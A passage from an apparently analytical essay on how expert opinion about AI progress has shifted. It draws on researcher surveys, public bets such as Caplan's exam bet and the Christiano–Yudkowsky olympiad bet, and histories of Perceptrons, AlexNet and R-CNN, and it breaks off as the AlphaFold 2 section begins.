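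Changes in the field's membership affect the average forecast more over longer periods. In all three rounds, respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those whose first degree was from North America. If the share of AI authors educated in Asia rises, the average predicted date will move earlier even if neither group changes its mind.

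### Results that the experts had missed

Alexander also scored the respondents' forecasts for 32 specific milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. When Alexander was writing, soon after ChatGPT's release, the 2016 respondents looked well calibrated, with six milestones placed too early and six too late. The 2022 respondents had placed nine too late and none too early.

Some of those nine had already happened. In 2019 an AI system called Pluribus beat leading professionals at poker, and all three judges who graded the milestones agreed that this was good enough to win the World Series of Poker. The 2022 respondents expected AI to reach that level in 2027. Perhaps the question confused them, since people do not expect to be asked when a past event will happen. But they did no better on five milestones they had expected to take between four and ten years, which ChatGPT reached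 about three months after the survey closed.

Alexander suggests that many respondents judged how hard each task sounded and then named a number of years to match. The extreme form of this habit is called Platt's Law, after the writer Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. Someone who always says "six years" will name 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. The survey's milestones slipped by a median of three years between those two rounds, half of what this habit would produce. Between 2022 and 2023, the habit would have moved the dates about a year later, but they moved a year earlier on average, so something else was affecting respondents' answers by then.

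Between 2016 and 2022, experts' expected dates for mathematical milestones moved by decades, while their date for human-level AI hardly changed. The expected date for AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, went from 2051 to 2027. The date for proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal went from 2066 to 2037. Even so, the 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem, both of which it had done by 2026.

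Some experts may remain sceptical simply because they have not heard of a result, especially researchers in a large field who mostly follow their own specialty. Only 7.6% of the 2023 survey respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people.

### All tasks and all occupations

In 2023 respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that did every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. Yet in all three rounds of the survey, respondents put the date for occupations more than sixty years after the date for tasks.

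Grace and colleagues do not know why. The occupations question followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and respondents had been asked to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

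Smaller changes of wording also mattered. Half the respondents named the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. In the 2023 survey, the 50% point for all tasks was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that analysts must make several judgement calls to turn the answers into a single curve. Each person gives only three points, so Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. Respondents who were given fixed years were usually not asked about anything more than 50 years ahead, so a date as distant as 2116 depends partly on the shape of the fitted curves.

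Many respondents probably had no settled forecast, since wording can move the answer by 69 years. The change between rounds is more reliable than any single date because AI Impacts used the same wordings each time. But it may often have been a change in first impressions. A researcher who had hardly considered the question in 2022 and guessed an earlier date in 2023 differs from a committed sceptic who changed their mind.

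### Newer rounds

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, still cites the 2047 date as the most recent from a large expert survey. The survey appeared in a journal in October 2025, but respondents had answered it in October 2023, before reasoning models were available.

AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024. The paper's title, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that forecasts have kept moving earlier. Sarma and colleagues find the same shift in prediction markets and in models based on computing power, and argue that agreement between independent methods makes the evidence stronger. But the methods are not fully independent, since forecasters read the same news and one another's forecasts. Sarma and colleagues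 also report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

Opinion on how fast AI should advance may have moved too. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys used different questions and sampled different people, so the gap between their results is only weak evidence that opinion has changed. Even if it has, researchers could want a slowdown either because they have come to expect rapid progress or because they trust the companies less.

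### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of AI that deals with human language, and language models came out of it. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of the field from May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. Respondents gave their own opinions and guessed what share of their colleagues would agree. The analysis covers 327 researchers, about 5% of those who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years.

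One statement was that existing techniques, scaled up with the computing power and data that could become available this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. Respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree, but only 17% did, the largest error on any question. They also underestimated support for the opposing view. Half thought that explicit representations of language structure based on linguistic theory would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% said the same of strong built-in assumptions designed by experts.

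Conformity therefore explains this scepticism poorly, since most of the sceptics believed that the field was about evenly split. Michael and colleagues suspect that popular discussion of large new models gave the false impression that scaling had already won over half the field. When an outspoken sceptic changes their mind, observers may conclude that the other sceptics are doing the same, even though a large, quieter majority remains sceptical.

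The mistake could also help a minority view spread. Michael and colleagues note that young researchers may avoid a topic if they think their colleagues do not value it. If newcomers believe that scaling has more support than it does, more of them may choose to work on it, which can change the field without persuading any sceptics. But a sceptic who learns from the survey that 83% of colleagues agree may feel less need to reconsider, and neither effect has much to do with whether scaling works.

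The statement about scaling was strong, so a respondent could reject it and still expect larger models to be extremely useful. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI. The sample was also biased. Almost three quarters of respondents worked in universities, where few people could train the largest models, and 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's main society.

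Language models have improved enormously since then, but that does not clearly settle the question. Developers made the models larger and also trained them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. An optimist about scaling can call this an established technique applied on a larger scale, while a sceptic can call it an addition that scaling needed. The sceptics' predictions have not clearly done better. In 2022, 61% of respondents thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would draw clearly on specific findings from the past 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. This surprised Michael and colleagues, because even the most-cited systems of 2022 did not seem to do so.

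### The AAAI survey of 2025

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, published a survey of 475 people. Of the respondents, 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

This result is hard to compare with the 83% who rejected the scaling statement in 2022, because the two surveys reached different groups and AGI is a more demanding goal than solving the practical problems of language processing. The similar levels of doubt therefore don't show that three years of striking results had little effect on sceptics. They could even mean that researchers had become more optimistic, since the later question was about a harder goal.

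Progress since then has counted against reading the 76% as a sign that existing methods were nearly exhausted. In the same month, the writer Benjamin Todd argued that four sources of progress would continue through 2028: training on more data, reinforcement learning, giving models more computing time to answer, and building better software around them to make agents. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that all four have continued so far. After comparing forecasts with 18 months of results, Todd concludes that AI experts underestimated progress, superforecasters and the public underestimated it even more, and Todd's own forecasts were also too low. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly, as what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

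None of this directly refutes the 76%, because a researcher who has seen AI solve the Navier–Stokes problem can still maintain that scaling will stop short of AGI. The AAAI question concerned a distant end point, so it did not record what the sceptics expected AI to be unable to do by 2026. How much a respondent has to revise depends on whether they expected such mathematics or thought it was decades away.

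### Planck's principle

Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth prevails because its opponents eventually die, an idea historians call Planck's principle. The principle combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other: that established scientists seldom change their minds, and that younger scientists accept new ideas more readily.

In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the principle by looking at whether and when 67 British scientists accepted that species evolve in the decade after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Most accepted it within those ten years, far too soon for deaths to explain the change. Those who still rejected it in 1869 were older on average, but age accounted for less than 10% of the variation in who accepted it. Among those who accepted it, older scientists did so about as quickly as younger ones.

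Age can explain less than 10% of the variation in acceptance and still make a noticeable difference. If 65% of the younger half of a field accepted a theory and 35% of the older half did, age group would account for only 9% of the variation. So the study is strong evidence against the claim that established scientists seldom convert, but weaker evidence against the claim that the young convert more readily. It also covers only one theory and a small group of scientists prominent enough to leave a record of their opinions.

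In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin used publication records to compare the specialties of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with those of similar scientists who lived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the specialty, while outsiders who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were more likely than usual to become highly cited.

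This supports part of what Planck said, since the presence of a leading figure seems to keep some new ideas out. Few of the stars had been in a position to block rivals directly, for example by editing journals or awarding grants, so outsiders may have been reluctant to challenge them. The study shows that new people entered a specialty after a star died. But because publication counts don't measure beliefs, it doesn't show whether the star, or anyone else already in the specialty, would have been persuaded by the newcomers' results.

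### A field that grows quickly

Death and retirement replace a field's members slowly. In a field of constant size where careers last 40 years, newcomers take about 20 years to make up half the members. In a field that doubles every three years, they make up half after three years even if nobody leaves. At least half of the language researchers in the 2022 survey had first published in the field in 2015 or later. The share in the whole field was probably higher, because the survey had relatively few students.

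When a field grows rapidly, its average opinion is therefore weaker evidence of what its members think. Growth can also skew the average, because people who join AI after an impressive result were often impressed by it. Meanwhile, a researcher who thinks the leading method is a dead end may move to another subject and drop out of surveys of active authors. Both processes make the field look more convinced without adding any evidence that the method will work. The same caution applies to publication counts, such as the surge of papers on neural networks after AlexNet, an image-recognition system, won a major contest in 2012.

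Because AI is growing, newcomers also don't have to wait for senior researchers to die before trying their ideas. Companies can hire them and give them computing power even if senior professors are sceptical, so those professors have less control over which ideas get tried than an eminent biologist may have had. Newcomers might then outnumber the sceptics within a few years while the sceptics' arguments remain unanswered. To find out whether the sceptics had been persuaded, researchers would need to record each person's answers under a lasting identifier, keep questioning people who leave the field, and report newcomers' answers separately.

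## Public bets on AI progress

Public bets are more useful than surveys for learning whether a particular sceptic has changed their mind, because the two bettors write down beforehand what result would settle their disagreement. Surveys can show that a field has become less sceptical, but they seldom show this for individuals. Bettors rarely write down how much the loser's wider opinion should change, and most of the arguing after a bet is about that.

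### An economist's exams

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that AI would not master his exams within six years. ChatGPT had earned a D on his latest midterm in labour economics, and Caplan estimated in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, took the other side at even odds, and each staked $500.

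By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI system that Barnett chooses. The system gets one attempt at each, and Caplan marks its answers as if they were a student's. Barnett wins if the system gets an A on at least five. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the marking unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can replace that exam with an earlier one.

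Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the exam that ChatGPT had done badly on, where 60 was enough for an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he concluded. He suspected at first that the exam had entered the training data through his blog, but friends who knew the field assured him that it had not. To make sure, he gave GPT-4 a newer exam, and it got another A (Caplan 2023, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*). He then compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who believed in the resurrection only once he had touched the wounds.

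Caplan's reversal is among the clearest cases of one result changing a sceptic's mind. He had written the questions and marked the answers himself, so he had little reason to distrust the test, and he checked the one auxiliary assumption that worried him. He also had less to lose than many sceptics, because his career did not depend on language models failing.

Caplan did not concede the bet, however, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. He would have roughly that chance if the AI system had a 90% probability of an A on each exam, independently of the others. Barnett marked the first exam separately in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* and also gave it an A, but he was not yet sure that GPT-4 could win the bet. Caplan had changed his opinion about the technology, but anyone who looked only at the unsettled bet would have missed it.

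Caplan remained sceptical about AI's effect on the economy. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms of a later bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Caplan pays $5,000 if the world economy in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 size, or at most half of it. Otherwise he receives $1,000. Leaving aside interest and inflation, the bet favours him only if he puts the combined chance of these outcomes below one in six. This is consistent with what he wrote about GPT-4, since AI can do very well on economics exams long before it makes the economy four times larger.

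### A fox wearing lipstick

In 2022 OpenAI's image model DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and some lipstick, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander expected ordinary improvements to fix such mistakes within months. One of his readers, Vitor, thought the mistakes showed that DALL-E 2 had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem might be as hard as building human-level AI.

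Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms they agreed to that June. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available image model five prompts, including the fox, and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win $100 if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail. The writer Gwern Branwen would judge any disagreement.

Three months later Alexander published *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, based on images from Google's Imagen. Many readers disagreed, and Surge AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, offered to have its staff grade the images. The staff accepted the results for one of the five prompts. They thought, for instance, that the bell on a llama's tail looked more like a globe and that a red basketball was too orange. Alexander withdrew his claim, and the bet remained open.

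| Date | Model | Prompts correct | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 (Alexander had claimed 3) | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Branwen |

Vitor conceded, but complained that Alexander had changed the terms by letting robots stand in for people when a model refused to draw humans. He also objected that Alexander had claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and then renewed it, all without consulting him. Alexander apologised in *Open Thread 390*. In his account of the concession, Alexander does not mention whether Vitor still thought that image models lacked a model of the world.

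Alexander concluded that human understanding differs from a machine's pattern-matching only in degree. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, objected in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He agrees that Alexander won the bet but denies that AI has mastered compositionality, the ability to build or understand a whole from its parts. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained models on them. Marcus also asked GPT-4o for a row of five figures, including a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four consecutive times.

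The terms were also loose in allowing ten tries per prompt. A model that draws each scene correctly in only one image out of ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. Over five prompts, it would win the bet about 77% of the time. GPT-4o got all five scenes right at the first attempt, but a much less reliable model could have won Alexander the same $100.

Contamination probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's success. Alexander replied that the model also handled new prompts of similar difficulty, and Marcus had found the same when he asked for a nightclub scene in which a scientist balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee. They mostly agree about the facts on harder prompts, since Alexander's own post included a complicated scene that GPT-4o got wrong. The bet is good evidence that image models had become much better at combining a few objects, but it could not settle whether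 they had a general ability. Marcus had never accepted it as a test of that, and had declined to get involved in 2022 because he thought it was a stupid bet.

### Probabilities for an olympiad gold

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve. In late 2021 they chose the International Mathematical Olympiad as a nearer-term question on which to compare their views. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI system built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano described the stake as "epistemic credit" rather than money, meaning that the result should affect how much weight other people give to each man's opinion.

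Yudkowsky gave the event a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%. If it happens, the weight given to Yudkowsky's views relative to Christiano's should double. If it doesn't, Christiano's relative weight should rise by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano later stopped recommending that anyone apply these figures directly, because neither had thought about the question for long.

Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his other beliefs, which very few bettors do. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. A silver or bronze would not change either probability. If he was consistent, four years without a gold should have lowered his 25% probability of transformative AI only to about 24%, since he had mostly expected no gold.

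He also said that a gold would be little evidence about whether AI progress is usually smooth, because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems and there was no existing trend to extrapolate. They had looked for bets on such deeper questions but found none that they could settle in time. One commenter, a former olympiad medallist, warned that a gold might not require much general ability. The five easiest problems in 2015 included two in geometry and two in algebra and number theory of kinds that suited specialised programs, so a machine could perhaps have scored 35 points out of 42 without being able to make any progress on the hardest problem.

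The July 2025 results settled the matter in Yudkowsky's favour. The two men had left the deadline somewhat ambiguous. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the end of 2025, while Christiano, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, preferred to count only systems built before that year's contest. According to a later comment on his original post, Christiano confirmed the market's final "yes".

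He does not appear to have said publicly whether he then raised his two probabilities. An AI system had won gold without solving the hardest problem, and his own rules called for a somewhat smaller change in that case. The result is also weak evidence that Yudkowsky is right about AI in general, since both men had thought a gold unlikely.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024, Marcus agreed to a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks. Ordinary adults can do four of them, such as following the plot of a new film. Two need an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs that cite only real cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other four are writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing an Oscar-quality screenplay, making a Nobel-quality scientific discovery,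 and converting published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

If AI can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges acceptable to both will decide. The panel may count a task nobody has tried as feasible if it would take only about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

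At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident of winning to expect to break even. But both men promised to donate the same sums whoever wins, so the bet only decides who chooses the charities. The odds are therefore weak evidence of Brundage's confidence. They are even weaker evidence of what Marcus believes, because he asked readers not to infer his beliefs from them.

Alexander, in *Links For January 2025*, thought Brundage had let Marcus off too easily. Marcus's public statements all sounded to him like claims that modern AI is mostly hype, yet Marcus could win even if AI made a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026. The terms give Brundage more leeway than this suggests, because he still wins if AI fails two of the ten tasks, but the criticism is basically right. If a system did the six easier tasks and also converted proofs, Brundage would still need it to produce the books,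 the screenplay or the discovery. Otherwise Marcus would win, even though success on seven of the ten tasks would be hard to reconcile with the view that AI is mostly hype.

The bet is still open. Soon after it began, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but that was before the mathematical results of 2026. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, was still unpersuaded in September. He wrote that machines still struggle to avoid making up facts and to write Pulitzer-worthy prose, both of which bear directly on the ten tasks. The judges, who have broad discretion under the terms, may also have to decide whether the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is a "Nobel-caliber" discovery and whether it needed little enough human help.

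### Conceding the bet and keeping the view

Some losers do revise their wider view. Barnett, who took the optimistic side against Caplan, had earlier taken the sceptical side of another bet with Tamay Besiroglu, who has since won a bet on AI mathematics against Daniel Litt. Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds that AI would reach no more than one of several milestones by 2026, such as scoring above 80% on every subject in the MMLU benchmark. In a comment on the forecasting question *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2026?*, one of them explained that they lost because "my AI timelines were simply too long". He added that if he had extrapolated past trends, he would have expected to lose.

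Other bettors expect to lose but change little else in their views. In *our bet on whether the ai market will crash*, a bettor who had predicted a crash by the end of 2026 lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about one in eight, but still considered a crash fairly likely. That can be reasonable, because a deadline can pass without refuting the forecast behind it. But it becomes an excuse if he keeps extending the deadline without becoming less confident.

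A bet cannot stop people from doing this, but it makes the practice easier to notice. Without written terms, Alexander could have gone on claiming that he had won in 2022, and Vitor could have said in 2025 that he had always meant something harder. Agreeing on terms also makes each side say what it expects, which can reveal that they disagree about less than they thought.

There are good reasons not to rely too much on bets. The economist Tyler Cowen, who lost a bet to Caplan about unemployment, complained that such bets end up being about the bettors' relative status. One reader of Caplan's *Tyler on the meta-lesson of our unemployment bet* (2016) thought this sounded like sour grapes but also found Caplan's gloating unseemly. If losing is humiliating, a loser has an extra reason to concede as little as possible. A long winning record can also mislead. According to an essay on Econlib, an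 economics website, some of Caplan's wins came against people who had predicted something unusual. Someone who always bets against unusual outcomes will usually win, but will be wrong about every technology that does change the world.

A contributor to an online forum on AI safety has proposed pairing bets with experiments. Two opposed experts, such as Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, would look for an experiment on which their predictions differ, and a team drawn from both camps would run it. Both experts would bet publicly on the outcome and promise in advance to concede publicly if they lost. The contributor cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts often claim to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they did. If nobody records the predictions first, both camps can say after each new experiment that they were right all along.

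It is hard to find a test that would settle a dispute about AI progress. Christiano and Yudkowsky searched for a clean disagreement and eventually chose a mathematics contest that both considered marginal to their dispute. The forecasters whom Rosenberg and colleagues brought together in 2023 spent weeks looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and found few that would narrow their disagreement much. Even when one sceptic publicly concedes, others can reply, as Marcus did to Alexander, that they would never have accepted the terms. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the bettor answers questions from his opponent, Michael Vassar, who had asked how to turn winning such bets "into people actually updating".

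The proposal would work better if both experts, like Christiano, also published the credences they would hold after each possible result. If neither result would change either expert's view much, they would know before paying for the experiment that it was unlikely to settle their dispute. They could also write the test questions late, to keep them out of the training data. Caplan's bet happens to do this, because it uses his six most recent midterms, some of which he may not have written yet.

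## Three results credited with turning a field

Three research results are reputed to have changed nearly every expert's mind, but in each case views changed more gradually than the usual story suggests. People say that a book ended research on neural networks in 1969, that an image-recognition contest revived it in 2012, and that the program AlphaFold 2 solved a fifty-year-old problem in biology in 2020.

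### Perceptrons, 1969

A neural network is a set of simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by numbers called weights, adds the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Researchers train the network by running it on examples, and a learning procedure adjusts the weights when its output is wrong.

Frank Rosenblatt developed the best-known early network, the perceptron, with money from the US Office of Naval Research. At a press event in July 1958, a simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of its field of view, and got 97 out of 100 right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected later machines to walk, talk and be conscious of their existence. According to Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), this annoyed supporters of symbolic AI,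 who wrote programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. One of them, Marvin Minsky, had been at school with Rosenblatt.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert analysed networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Such a network computes many simple features of an image, each usually from a small part of it, and outputs "yes" if the weighted sum of these features exceeds a threshold.

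The simplest task a weighted vote cannot do is "exclusive or", which means answering "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Let the weights on the two inputs be *a* and *b*.

- With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the answer must be "no", so θ is at least 0.
- With one input on, the answer must be "yes", so *a* and *b* are each greater than θ.
- With both on, the sum *a* + *b* is therefore greater than 2θ, which is at least θ, and the network wrongly answers "yes".

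Minsky and Papert used similar algebra to show that a perceptron cannot detect whether a figure is in one piece if each of its features covers only a small circle of the image. They drew four versions of a long figure that differ only at the two ends. The original is in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both leaves the figure in two pieces. The figure is too long for any feature to cover both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the vote add up. If each change alone is enough to turn a "no" into a "yes", both together must also give an incorrect "yes".

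Minsky and Papert also proved related results for features that can each look at a limited number of points anywhere in the image. Judging whether a figure is connected requires that number to grow with the size of the image. Judging parity (whether the number of black points is odd or even) requires at least one feature that looks at every point. An ordinary computer program can do both tasks easily.

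Adding a layer removes the simplest of these limits. For "exclusive or", a middle unit that switches on only when both inputs are on can send the output unit a signal of −2, which cancels the two inputs. Neural-network researchers knew this by the early 1960s, but they had no good procedure for training more than one layer. The book contained only an "intuitive judgement" on that question, that the extension would be "sterile". Olazaran considers this the weakest part of its case.

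The theorems would be true whether or not anyone ever found a way to train larger networks, so they provided almost no evidence either way on that question, at least for specialists who already knew what a single layer could not do. Outsiders who had believed the newspapers had more reason to lose confidence.

Many of the researchers who gave up neural networks did so before the book appeared. Olazaran follows the three main American groups. The team at the Stanford Research Institute moved to robotics, within symbolic AI, after its funding ran out in 1966. Bernard Widrow's group had trouble with its machines and turned to engineering problems such as antennas and telephone systems. Rosenblatt carried on but could not get money for a large machine, and a former official of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that this was well before the book came out. Minsky and Papert's arguments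 were widely known by the mid-1960s, so they may still have contributed.

Neither Rosenblatt's group nor Widrow accepted that the theorems discredited neural networks. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that the single-layer perceptron had only been a "temporary handhold". He added that people are bad at judging parity too, since nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. Widrow thought the mathematics was good but irrelevant to the more complicated networks his group had been using. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. A few researchers, including Stephen Grossberg in the United States and Teuvo Kohonen and Geoffrey Hinton in Europe, continued to work on neural networks through the 1970s.

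Olazaran concludes that social factors ended the controversy. Both sides could have gone on arguing, but symbolic AI had the leading laboratories, the support of the Pentagon's research agency and a close association with the digital computer, which was improving quickly. In a 1996 article, Olazaran argues that the official reading of the book as proof that neural networks had no future resulted from symbolic AI establishing itself as the legitimate approach. People rewrote that history after neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

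Olazaran is right that the theorems did not justify abandoning multilayer networks. But the thesis goes too far in claiming that technical superiority results from closing a controversy and so cannot cause the closure. At the time, nobody could train multilayer networks well, and Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt, thought a larger machine would have been pointless with the available hardware. The controversy reopened after David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation in 1986, a procedure that works out how much each weight in each layer contributed to an error. The technical advance was not enough by itself, however, since Paul Werbos had developed a similar algorithm in the 1970s and met resistance when he tried to apply it to neural networks.

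Minsky and Papert's accounts of the book also changed. In 1981 Minsky said there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". By 1988 neural networks were fashionable again, and in *One AI or Many?* Papert (1988) blamed the culture of AI for treating the book as proof that all neural networks were bad. He pointed out that more than half of the book was about things perceptrons could do, but admitted to "some hostility" and to wanting to stop money going to misleading applications. Olazaran notes that by then both men had an interest in playing down their part in the rejection of neural networks.

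Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* reports that membership of the main AI interest group in the United States almost tripled between 1973 and mid-1978, from 1,241 to 3,500. This conflicts with versions of the story in which AI as a whole shrank in the 1970s. Many of the new members joined a field that already took the symbolic approach for granted, so neural networks' share of the field could shrink even if few of their supporters changed their minds.

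In the foreword to a reissue of *Perceptrons*, Bottou (2017) argues that whether the book killed research on perceptrons is the wrong question, and that it is more useful to ask what Minsky and Papert understood that neural-network researchers had missed.

### AlexNet and R-CNN, 2012 to 2014

In 2012 most computer-vision researchers still thought people had to design vision systems carefully by hand, for example by choosing which edges and textures to look for. Around that time, the field's leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) tell this story in a prologue to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the republished version of their 2012 paper.

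Jitendra Malik of the University of California, Berkeley, was one of the sceptics. In Communications of the ACM in 2017, he recalled telling Hinton that vision researchers would need to see results on the real-world datasets they used to be convinced. The scepticism was reasonable, because neural networks had done well on small collections of images that the field regarded as toys, such as handwritten digits, but had had little success on the benchmarks vision researchers cared about.

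The ImageNet competition gave each team about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories for training. A system could name five categories for each test photograph, and its answer counted as an error if the correct category was not among them. The organisers did not release the 2012 test answers. Krizhevsky and colleagues' network, now called AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. With at least 100,000 test images, luck could explain only a small fraction of a percentage point of that gap.

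AlexNet was similar in design to networks from the 1980s, with some technical improvements. It had 60 million parameters, and its developers trained it for five or six days on two graphics processors made for video games. They concluded that earlier deep networks had disappointed because they had far too little labelled data and computing power. If so, the sceptics of the 1990s had judged the networks of their day correctly but were wrong to expect larger ones to disappoint too.

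Malik was at the workshop where the team presented its results, and remembers that everyone was impressed but that many had doubts.

- The network named the main object in a photograph, and might not do as well at other tasks, such as object detection, where a system must find every object and draw a box around it.
- Success might depend on fragile choices that other groups could not reproduce.
- The training method improves the weights in small steps and may stop at a solution that is merely better than its neighbours, so there was no guarantee that it would find a good one.

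Detection became the central doubt. Malik and three Berkeley colleagues tested it on PASCAL VOC, a detection benchmark on which progress had stalled. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) describes their system, R-CNN, which used an existing method to propose about 2,000 regions of an image that might contain an object, ran each region through a network like AlexNet, and then classified it. R-CNN scored 53.3% on a measure that rewards finding the objects and penalises false alarms. This was more than 30% better, in relative terms, than the previous best, so the previous best must have been about 41% or lower.

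The conference version, *Rich Feature Hierarchies* (2014), says that this settled the question "decisively". It did settle whether such networks could do detection as well as classification. Other groups dealt with the worry about fragility by getting good results in many settings, which was easier because the code for both AlexNet and R-CNN was public. The theoretical worry was still unanswered in 2017, when Malik wrote that there was no convincing proof that the training method was robust, but researchers had stopped waiting for one because the method kept working.

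Malik dates the change to "within a year or two" of the workshop. That was quick for a whole field, but it means many experts who saw AlexNet's score did not consider the question settled until they or others had done more experiments. Malik mentions no holdouts, so the account gives little idea of how many there were.

The people telling this story have a stake in it. Krizhevsky and colleagues call the change "an overdue paradigm shift" and say their opponents had assumed such a network would never succeed. Malik remembers a milder view, that neural networks could not compete with hand-designed methods. He co-authored R-CNN, so he has some reason to remember detection as the decisive test.

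*A Brief History of Visual Object Detection* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025), an award talk, presents AlexNet as "The Deep Learning Revolution" but also includes the 2012 debate. The talk shows that R-CNN still relied on a hand-designed method for proposing regions, which Ren, He and colleagues replaced with a neural network in 2015, so the sceptics' methods remained part of the best systems for some time after AlexNet. AlexNet looks more decisive in hindsight than it did at the workshop, as Lakatos said of crucial experiments.

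### AlphaFold 2, 2020

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Biologists had tried for about fifty years to predict it from the amino acid sequence alone.

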